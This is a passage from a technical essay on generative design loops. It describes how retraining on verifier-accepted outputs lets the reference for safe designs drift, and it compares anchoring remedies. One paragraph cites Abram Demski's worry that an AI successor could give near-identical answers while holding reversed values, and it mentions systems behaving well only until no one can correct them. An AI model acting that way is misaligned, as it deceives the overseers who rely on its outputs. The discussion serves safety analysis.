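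SafeOpt guarantees that the search will avoid unsafe designs, whereas ActFlow's main guarantee is that the model will eventually cover everything reachable. If some reachable valid designs are dangerous to people, the theorem implies that the model will learn to generate them too.

#### Results

The experiments compared ActFlow with two simpler loops that retrain a model on its own output, one on all of it and the other only on what the verifier accepts. In the table, clusters are groups of clearly different valid designs, and distance is a standard measure of how far the output has moved from the original model's. Peptide and protein distances are on different scales and can't be compared with each other.

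| Task and measure | Original model | Retrained on everything | Retrained on valid output | ActFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules: clusters | 35.9 | 44.7 | 89.3 | 144.3 |
| Peptides: clusters | 44.3 | 0 | 59.7 | 358.3 |
| Peptides: valid | 39% | 0% | 71% | 42% |
| Peptides: distance | 0 | no valid output | 3.2 | 59.2 |
| Proteins: clusters | 66.5 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 102.8 |
| Proteins: valid | 71% | 68% | 88% | 84% |
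| Proteins: distance | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 5.45 |

ActFlow clearly found more kinds of valid design in all three tasks. For proteins, retraining on valid output raised the share of valid designs but lost about a quarter of the clusters, much like the narrowing in earlier loops. ActFlow's output also moved much further from the original model, which the paper counts as a success. It moved a long way even for peptides, where the penalty was tied to the original model. This was probably because the penalty was very weak.

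The verifiers check something much narrower than safety. For small molecules, software checks that the atoms have possible bonds and form one connected piece. For peptides, it checks that the text describing the molecule can be decoded into amino acids. For proteins, a learned predictor must be confident enough about the folded shape. Ricin and botulinum toxin, two of the poisons in the burrito example, are proteins that fold into definite shapes, so a foldability check gives no particular reason to reject them.

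In a simpler experiment, the valid region was five squares of a three-by-three checkerboard that touch only at their corners. The original model covered 1.2% of this region. ActFlow raised coverage to 94%, while retraining on valid output left it at 1.1%. If one of those squares represented designs that injure people, ActFlow would have taught the model to generate most of them, because covering 94% of five equal squares means covering at least 71% of each one.

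This isn't a failure by the method's own standards. According to the paper, an invalid sample in scientific discovery leads to a rejected query rather than an unsafe action, and ActFlow doesn't restrict its search to a safe set. A laboratory that tests every molecule for toxicity before anyone takes it could reasonably use ActFlow to find candidates. It would be a mistake to treat "valid" as "safe" and use the accepted designs as precedents for products.

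### A whitelist that grows

In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested a different way to extend precedent. A system would keep a whitelist of acceptable situations and fall back on a safe baseline policy whenever it was outside them. The whitelist could grow over time. Shah offered this as a less capable but safer option if a more ambitious safety property proved too hard to get right.

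For the manufacturer, the baseline might be the original 4.0 mm lid. If the search proposed a design that wasn't on the whitelist, the factory would make the original instead. This approach is attractive because an overly strict list causes a visible and fairly harmless failure. As Shah describes it, the system can't do its task because the whitelist restricts it too much, and people can then decide whether to extend the list. He preferred this to looking for a method that would work at any level of capability, but he noted that people must still be able to fix problems. The plan would fail if the system behaved well only until nobody could correct it.

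His comment doesn't specify how a situation gets onto the whitelist, and nearly everything in a design loop depends on that. If the manufacturer adds any lid that passes the strength test and resembles one already listed, the whitelist is the same as the drifting pool. If it adds lids only when their measured fatigue life justifies them, the whitelist grows as the safe-exploration rule allows. The baseline helps in both cases, because the manufacturer would still be making a lid it knows to be safe when it discovered a mistake.

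### How the chain can break

The most likely failure is that nobody measures the relevant kind of safety. If the manufacturer had no fatigue-testing machine and applied the safe-exploration rule to static strength, with a correct *L*, every step would satisfy the inequality. The search would still pass the hazard threshold and stop just above 2.0 mm.

Later versions of SafeOpt can handle several safety measurements at once, so the manufacturer could add one for each hazard it knows about. A hazard that nobody has written down has no measurement, so the rule can't replace conservatism.

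The second weakness is that a hazard can appear suddenly. Suppose a lid of 2.81 mm lasts 16,000 cycles but one of 2.79 mm buckles and lasts only 3,000. The third lid in the fatigue table, at 2.88 mm, shows no sign of trouble, and the rule then permits one of 2.69 mm, which fails. A valid *L* would have to be at least 650,000 cycles per millimetre. With that value, the search would need about fifty lids to get from 4.0 mm to the edge of the drop. If each fatigue test took three months, the search would take more than twelve years, because each test has to wait for the previous result.

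Thiokol's bench test on O-rings shows that an estimate of *L* based on safe data can be badly wrong. Between 100°F and 75°F, each degree of cooling added about 0.1 seconds to the time a ring took to regain contact, but between 75°F and 50°F it added more than 20 seconds on average. An engineer who used only the two warmer results would have underestimated the rate between 75°F and 50°F by a factor of more than 200.

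Finally, the distance measure may leave out something that matters to people. If the manufacturer measures distance only by thickness, a lid that is 0.1 mm thinner and made of a brittle alloy counts as close to the original, and the rule would approve it by a wide margin.

Abram Demski ran into the same difficulty when he discussed repairs to his question-answering scheme in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. He wanted each system to choose its successor from among its near neighbours, on the assumption that nearby systems are safe. That fails if a single small change can reverse a system's values. He therefore suggested comparing systems by their answers rather than their internal settings, but saw that this might not be enough either, because a system could give nearly identical answers and still prefer a successor with reversed values. Comparing the successors as well, and then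 their successors, would catch more of these cases, but the work required would grow rapidly.

### Which loops qualify

A loop can qualify for one hazard but not another. Engineers tuning a chemical reactor's controller can measure the reactor's peak temperature in every trial and compare it with a fixed limit. If they know from the physics how quickly that temperature can change with the settings, each safe trial is a sound basis for a slightly bolder one with respect to overheating. The lid loop with a fatigue-testing machine qualifies for cracking in the same way.

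Other loops have the same structure but don't measure safety. ActFlow measures validity at every step, and the original lid loop measures strength. Antoniuk and colleagues' search selected for density and heat of formation but did not at first account for stability. In each case, the measurements justify confidence only in the measured properties. A rule that keeps each design close to the previous ones doesn't help, because closeness limits the possible loss of safety only if someone also knows the starting margin and *L*.

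One kind of safety value, the harm a design does to the people who use it, does include hazards nobody has named. A manufacturer could sell a slightly thinner lid, follow it for ten years, count every injury and return, and only then use it as a precedent. It would still need reason to believe that the next lid couldn't be much worse, but it wouldn't need to know about cracking in advance. Human engineers working slowly may come fairly close to this without intending to, if each generation of a product spends years in people's homes before the next one replaces it. A loop with monthly rounds can't wait that long before every step, so its reference would have to stay fixed while the evidence came in.

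## Ways to stop the reference from moving, and what they cost

The manufacturer can hold the reference still without stopping the loop, because it can keep refitting its performance predictor. Some remedies keep the reference completely fixed, while others limit how far or how fast it can move.

### Weighting by the original distribution

*Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) introduces CbAS, a method that lets the search model move every round but corrects for the movement whenever it refits the model. CbAS starts with a distribution *p*₀ fitted to the original designs and a predictor that estimates how likely a design is to reach a target score. Each round has four steps.

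1. Draw designs from the current search model, *q*ₜ.
2. Raise the target to a chosen percentile of the latest predicted scores, and never lower it.
3. Give each design *x* the weight [*p*₀(*x*)/*q*ₜ(*x*)] · *P*(*x* reaches the target).
4. Fit the next search model to the weighted designs.

The ratio in step 3 cancels the bias that the search model has already acquired. Suppose the search model's lids now average 3.0 mm, with the original spread of 0.25 mm. Leaving predicted scores aside, a 3.25 mm lid then counts about 55 times as much as a 3.0 mm one, because it is more common among the originals and rarer in the search model's output. The ratio keeps every round aimed at the original distribution restricted to designs that reach the target, instead of letting selection compound as each refit builds on the last.

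Brookes and colleagues first tested CbAS on an artificial curve with two peaks. They trained one predictor on data from only half the range, and its predictions kept rising where the true curve fell to zero. CbAS settled near a real peak, at a point with a higher true value than the point with the highest prediction.

A larger test used fluorescent proteins. The team fitted a model to real brightness measurements and treated its output as the true brightness, then trained the predictors and *p*₀ on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth. They compared CbAS with seven other methods, using three kinds of predictor and three runs for each. The three methods without any prior found sequences that were predicted to be bright but were not. CbAS reached the highest true brightness. One of those three methods is essentially CbAS without the ratio, so the comparison isolates the effect of the anchor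 fairly well. But the test concerns errors in a predictor, and gives no direct evidence about hazards that no predictor covers.

The weights also don't limit how demanding the target can become. If the target were a weight that only lids of 2.5 mm or less could reach, and the predictor were certain about weight, every lid CbAS produced would be dangerous. The original distribution would determine only which dangerous lids were most common. The divergence from the originals would be about 20.7 nats, the negative logarithm of one in a billion. A manufacturer can prevent this by fixing the target at a level that, say, a tenth of the original designs reach. CbAS then acts as a quantilizer on the original distribution, and a hazard with an original share of *c* stays below 10*c* in every round.

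CbAS is still a common point of comparison; *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) tests it among twelve well-known methods for designing biological sequences. Its successors vary in how strictly they keep the reference fixed. In *Variational Search Distributions*, Steinberg, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) refit the predictor with new measurements every round but penalize divergence from a fixed prior. On three nearly complete datasets of protein and DNA variants, their method did best on most measures, while a version without the penalty collapsed to a single design. However, the prior in those experiments made every possible sequence equally likely, so the penalty preserved variety but could not keep the search near known designs.

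More recent methods can let the anchor move. *Active Flow Matching* (Grewal, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to generators for which the probability of a given design, which CbAS needs for its ratio, is unavailable. One version penalizes divergence from a base model, but this is typically the previous round's solution or a lagging copy of the current model. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) uses a penalty to keep the search near designs that are plausible under a generative model. That plausibility depends on the current search context, so it could shift as earlier results enter the context. When a method is described as having a "prior", an engineer should therefore check which round it comes from.

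### Keeping original data in every refit

A simpler remedy is to include original designs in the training data every time the model is retrained. This works well when nobody selects among the generated designs. Earlier research proved that the retraining loop is stable if less than a third of the data are generated. Ferbach and colleagues extend the proof to any generated share, provided the best available model fits the original data closely enough. A loop that starts near that model then returns to it exponentially fast.

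Selection changes the result, because it pushes the loop away from the original distribution every round. Let *m* be the ratio of generated to original data, and suppose each generated design is the winner among *K* candidates. Selection makes a design at most *K* times as common per round, so if no design has so far become more than *c* times as common as it was originally, the limit after the next refit is

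(1 + *mKc*)/(1 + *m*).

Take *K* = 2 and *m* = 0.5, so that a third of the training data are generated. The limit starts at 1 and rises to 1.33, 1.56 and 1.70 in the first three rounds, but never exceeds 2. In general it stays below 1/(1 − *m*(*K* − 1)). Ferbach and colleagues state the result as a bound on the KL divergence from the reference,

−log(1 − *m*(*K* − 1)),

which is 0.69 nats in this case. The bound requires *m* to be less than 1/(*K* − 1), which is the same as keeping the generated share of the data below 1/*K*. A loop that picks the best of two can use almost half generated data, but one that picks the best of ten has to stay below a tenth. (The moving average of lid thickness had a limit, *v*/(1 − *v*), for any generated share below one, because the half-millimetre rule also restrained each step.)

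The limit on how common a design can become is very useful against hazards nobody has written down. For example, it keeps thin lids rare even if nobody knows that they crack. With *K* = 2 and *m* = 0.5, lids of 2.5 mm or less, originally about one in a billion, can never exceed two in a billion of the model's output, or four in a billion of the winners selected from it.

The bound assumes each model reproduces its training data exactly. A generator that extrapolates could produce dangerous designs more often than the bound allows. The original lids must also enter the training data without having to pass the current closeness test.

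The loop can still improve under this arrangement. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of e^*r*, where *r* is the reward, stays above its original level whenever designs differ in reward. In their classifier-confidence experiment, the average reward still rose before levelling off when they mixed in real images at *m* = 0.5. The classes also stayed balanced. If each generated image they kept was the winner of a separate group of twenty, selection was much too strong for the bound to apply, which suggests that the bound is conservative.

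### Limiting total drift from a stored baseline

Many methods restrict how far a model can move in one round. Brookes and colleagues point out that a KL limit on each iteration does not limit the total movement over many iterations. Gupta and Zou's DNA-design method repeatedly replaces the oldest sequences in its training set with new ones that score above a threshold. Gupta and Zou argue that this slow turnover keeps the generator near its original data if the process does not run for too long, but Brookes and colleagues object that the method gives no clear way to decide how long is too long.

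A limit on total drift can stop a loop that a per-round limit would allow to continue. In the twelve-round lid example, the loop moved 0.125 nats per round, so it would never have exceeded a per-round limit of that size. Because steady drift grows with the square of the number of rounds, a total limit of 2 nats would have stopped the loop after round 4, at an average of 3.5 mm, long before dangerous lids became common.

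How the manufacturer measures total drift matters a great deal for rare hazards. KL divergence is an average over all designs, so a large increase in one rare kind of design can add little to it. In the worst case, a limit of 2 nats would let a hazard grow from one in a billion to about 11% of all designs. Capping the ratio between a design's current and original probability is much stricter. With a cap of 100, the same hazard cannot exceed one in ten million.

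Prinster and colleagues use a ratio cap of this kind. Their method combines an optimized generator with a policy known to be safe, which here would be a generator of lids similar to the originals. For each design, it takes the smaller of the design's probability under the optimized generator and β times its probability under the safe one. It then rescales these values to get the probabilities with which it proposes designs. It chooses β by starting with a very cautious value and raising it until the estimated rate of violations, plus an allowance for the next unseen design, would exceed the user's tolerance.

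In a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological sequences, more than 80% of proposals soon became infeasible without the cap. With the cap, Prinster and colleagues could hold that share to a chosen level. When they tolerated more than 60% infeasible proposals, the capped search did slightly better than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A laboratory that can throw away bad sequences could accept such a high tolerance, but a maker of pressure cookers could not accept it for dangerous lids.

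The guarantee holds on average and covers only violations that somebody measures. If the manufacturer chose β from the results of its strength test, every thin lid would pass, and the results would give no reason to keep β low. For an unwritten hazard, engineers have to set the cap by judgment, keep it fixed, and avoid resetting the baseline when the budget runs out. If they reset it every four rounds in the lid example, the loop would reach 2.5 mm on the same schedule as before.

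### Re-testing the original precedents

A manufacturer can also check for drift by testing whether the original lids still look normal, rather than whether a new lid does. The half-millimetre rule rejects about 5% of the original lids at the start. In the fixed-size pool, the results would change as follows.

| Lids added | Pool average (mm) | Originals rejected | Thinnest admissible lid (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
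| 0 | 4.00 | 5% | 3.50 |
| 50 | 3.75 | 16% | 3.25 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 98% | 2.50 |

By the time the rule accepts a 2.5 mm lid, it would reject nearly every lid that people have cooked with safely for ten years. A manufacturer that agreed in advance to stop the loop when the rule rejected 15% of the original lids would stop it after about 50 additions, without needing to know anything about cracking.

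Re-testing also works better than scoring new lids one at a time when there are many features. With 200 recorded features, a 3.0 mm lid was hard to distinguish from an ordinary original. But if the pool's average thickness falls to 3.0 mm, the mean squared distance of 100 originals from the pool's average rises from about 200 to 216. The inspector scores the same lids each time, so chance differences in their other features cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of less than one point.

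Re-testing the originals can miss a reference that has expanded but still accepts them. Suppose the manufacturer keeps every lid and re-estimates the permitted range from the pool's spread. After about 70 additions, the range runs from 2.5 mm to 4.7 mm. It accepts a dangerous lid but rejects *fewer* than 1% of the originals, so the re-test result looks better than it did at the start. To detect the expansion, the manufacturer should also store some designs that the original reference rejected, such as lids of 3.0 mm and 5.0 mm, and check that the current reference still rejects them.

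The pool may have moved for a good reason, such as a better alloy, so a failed re-test doesn't prove that the new designs are dangerous. It is a reason to look at the change and decide whether there is evidence for it. This review only helps if somebody has the authority to stop the loop.

### Provenance and probation

These remedies all depend on knowing which designs are original. A provenance record should state who or what made each design, which earlier designs it came from, which tests it passed, and how many people have used it and for how long. If a lid cracks years later, the manufacturer can then remove its design from the pool, recompute the reference, and find the later designs that no longer qualify.

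Such a record also lets the manufacturer keep separate pools of designs for its two models. The manufacturer can use an accepted lid to train the performance predictor immediately, because the lid's measured weight and strength are real data. It adds the lid to the precedents only after people have used it in their kitchens for a trial period.

Suppose probation lasts ten years, and the reference then moves all the way to the lids that have completed it. The manufacturer sells 3.5 mm lids from the start, 3.0 mm lids from year 10 and 2.5 mm lids from year 20. The 2.5 mm lids begin to crack in year 25, five years before they could become precedents. The manufacturer can withdraw them and return to a reference in which every lid has a decade of safe use. In the monthly loop, by contrast, nearly every lid in the pool was defective when the first one cracked.

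Probation has to last longer than the hazard takes to appear. With a three-year period, the 2.5 mm lids would go on sale in year 6 and become precedents in year 9, two years before the first crack. Nobody knows how long an unwritten hazard will take to appear, so the safest choice is probably the product's expected working life. Even then, probation only prevents the first 2.5 mm lids from being used to justify thinner ones. It doesn't protect the people who buy those first lids.

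### What a fixed reference costs

The most obvious drawback is lost improvement. With *K* = 2 and *m* = 0.5, no lid can become more than twice as common as it was originally, so the lightest possible pool is the thinner half of the originals, which averages about 3.80 mm. The manufacturer gives up most of the safe savings between 4.0 and 2.5 mm to protect against a hazard it cannot confirm exists.

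Engineers can estimate how much performance their own product would lose with the anchor by comparing the best of many designs from the unadapted generator with the best from the adapted loop. *Steering topology distributions for unified generative design of architected metamaterials* includes a baseline of this kind to separate what the pretrained generator contributes from what adaptation adds. The comparison measures only performance, so it can't show whether the anchor is worth the loss.

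Probation has a different drawback, which is delay. The manufacturer in the ten-year example has to wait a decade to sell a 3.0 mm lid that was safe all along. If the thicker lids are so heavy that some cooks drop them, the delay causes injuries. A fatigue-testing machine and a safe-exploration rule would establish much sooner that the lid was safe from cracking, but only after someone had identified cracking as a hazard.

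An anchor also preserves the original designs' faults. When two thirds of the training data are original, every original design keeps at least two thirds of its original share, however badly it performs. If 3% of the original lids have a steam vent that clogs, at least 2% of the lids in the reference will always have one. The manufacturer should remove such lids when it finds them. Removing a design because it has hurt someone is much safer than adding one because it passed a test, although repeated removals can also shift the reference.

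Even good originals become less relevant with age. A supplier may stop making the old alloy, or cooks may move from gas burners to induction hobs that heat the metal differently. Ten years of safe use on gas is then weaker evidence that the same lid is safe. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee similarly depends on stable conditions of use. They suggest recalibrating when conditions shift, and detecting shifts with *conformal martingales*, tests that build up evidence of a change as data arrive. At some point the manufacturer needs new originals, from human designers or from lids that have completed probation under the new conditions.

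None of these anchors reduces the risk already present in the first round. Freezing the data would not have prevented the biggest loss of stability in Antoniuk and colleagues' molecule search, because that loss came in round 1. A constant risk per design also adds up over a long loop. If one lid in a thousand has a hidden defect in every round, 100 rounds of twenty lids will produce about two defective designs.

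### When the "originals" come from other loops

A manufacturer that runs short of original lids may buy more from outside. If half of its additions are generated and half are bought, drift should be limited to one radius, or 0.5 mm. But if competitors have been copying its recent lids, some of the bought lids will be no thicker than the current pool and won't pull it back toward 4.0 mm. If half of the bought lids are like this, the limit doubles to two radii, at which point a 2.5 mm lid becomes admissible.

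Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on real data, on each other's outputs, and on outputs that people have selected. They prove that the two models converge if both use a large enough share of real data. How well each model satisfies its users then differs from what training on real data alone would achieve by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

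Selection that would help a single model can do harm when two models are linked. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, using more human-selected data for one model improved the other when the link was weak but made it worse when the link was strong. They also give an example in which a model's own selected data make it worse. People's selections push the model one unit in the direction they want and one unit down on a second feature. The other model's response turns that second push into a loss of 1.5 units in the wanted direction, for a net loss of half a unit. The example shows that a reversal is mathematically possible, but with these numbers repeated retraining would move the models away from that end point, so the simulation is better evidence for a practical problem.

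Buying from several lid suppliers may provide less protection than it seems to if they train on one another's catalogues, because they are then not independent sources of precedent. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, show that the amount of synthetic data a model can safely use depends on the whole network. Their guarantee of stability fails if a disturbance can grow as it travels around any closed circuit of models. Models that share data also become more alike. In the simplest case, where half of each model's training data are synthetic and come equally from every model in the network, the variance between models falls to a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. In tests with four image generators, more synthetic data and denser links also generally reduced the differences between models.

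Screening bought data can help, but it requires some data of known origin. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection of texts by its vocabulary, its share of rare phrases, and how much several language models disagree about how predictable it is. It compares these figures with those of a sample known to predate the widespread use of text generators. The score ranked collections fairly reliably by how much generated text they contained, even for unseen families of generators. The tests were small and covered only English text, and removing more text than had been generated risked discarding good human writing. A similar screen for lids would need a dated archive of designs from before the loops began, which a manufacturer can't recreate later.

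| Remedy | What it bounds | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by the original distribution | Preferences carried over from earlier rounds | A stored original distribution, and a search model that can report how probable each design is | How extreme the target becomes |
| Keep original data in every refit | How common any design can become, if the generated share is below 1/*K* | Genuine originals that skip the current closeness test | Faults in the originals, and generators that extrapolate |
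| Limit total drift | Distance from the baseline; for rare hazards, a cap on the probability ratio | A stored baseline that nobody resets | Hazards already common in the baseline |
| Re-test the originals | How far the reference moves away before someone notices | Stored originals and stored rejects, and authority to stop the loop | Whether the new designs are safe |
| Provenance and probation | How far the reference can move before a slow hazard appears | Records of use, and a wait longer than the hazard's delay | Harm to the first users |
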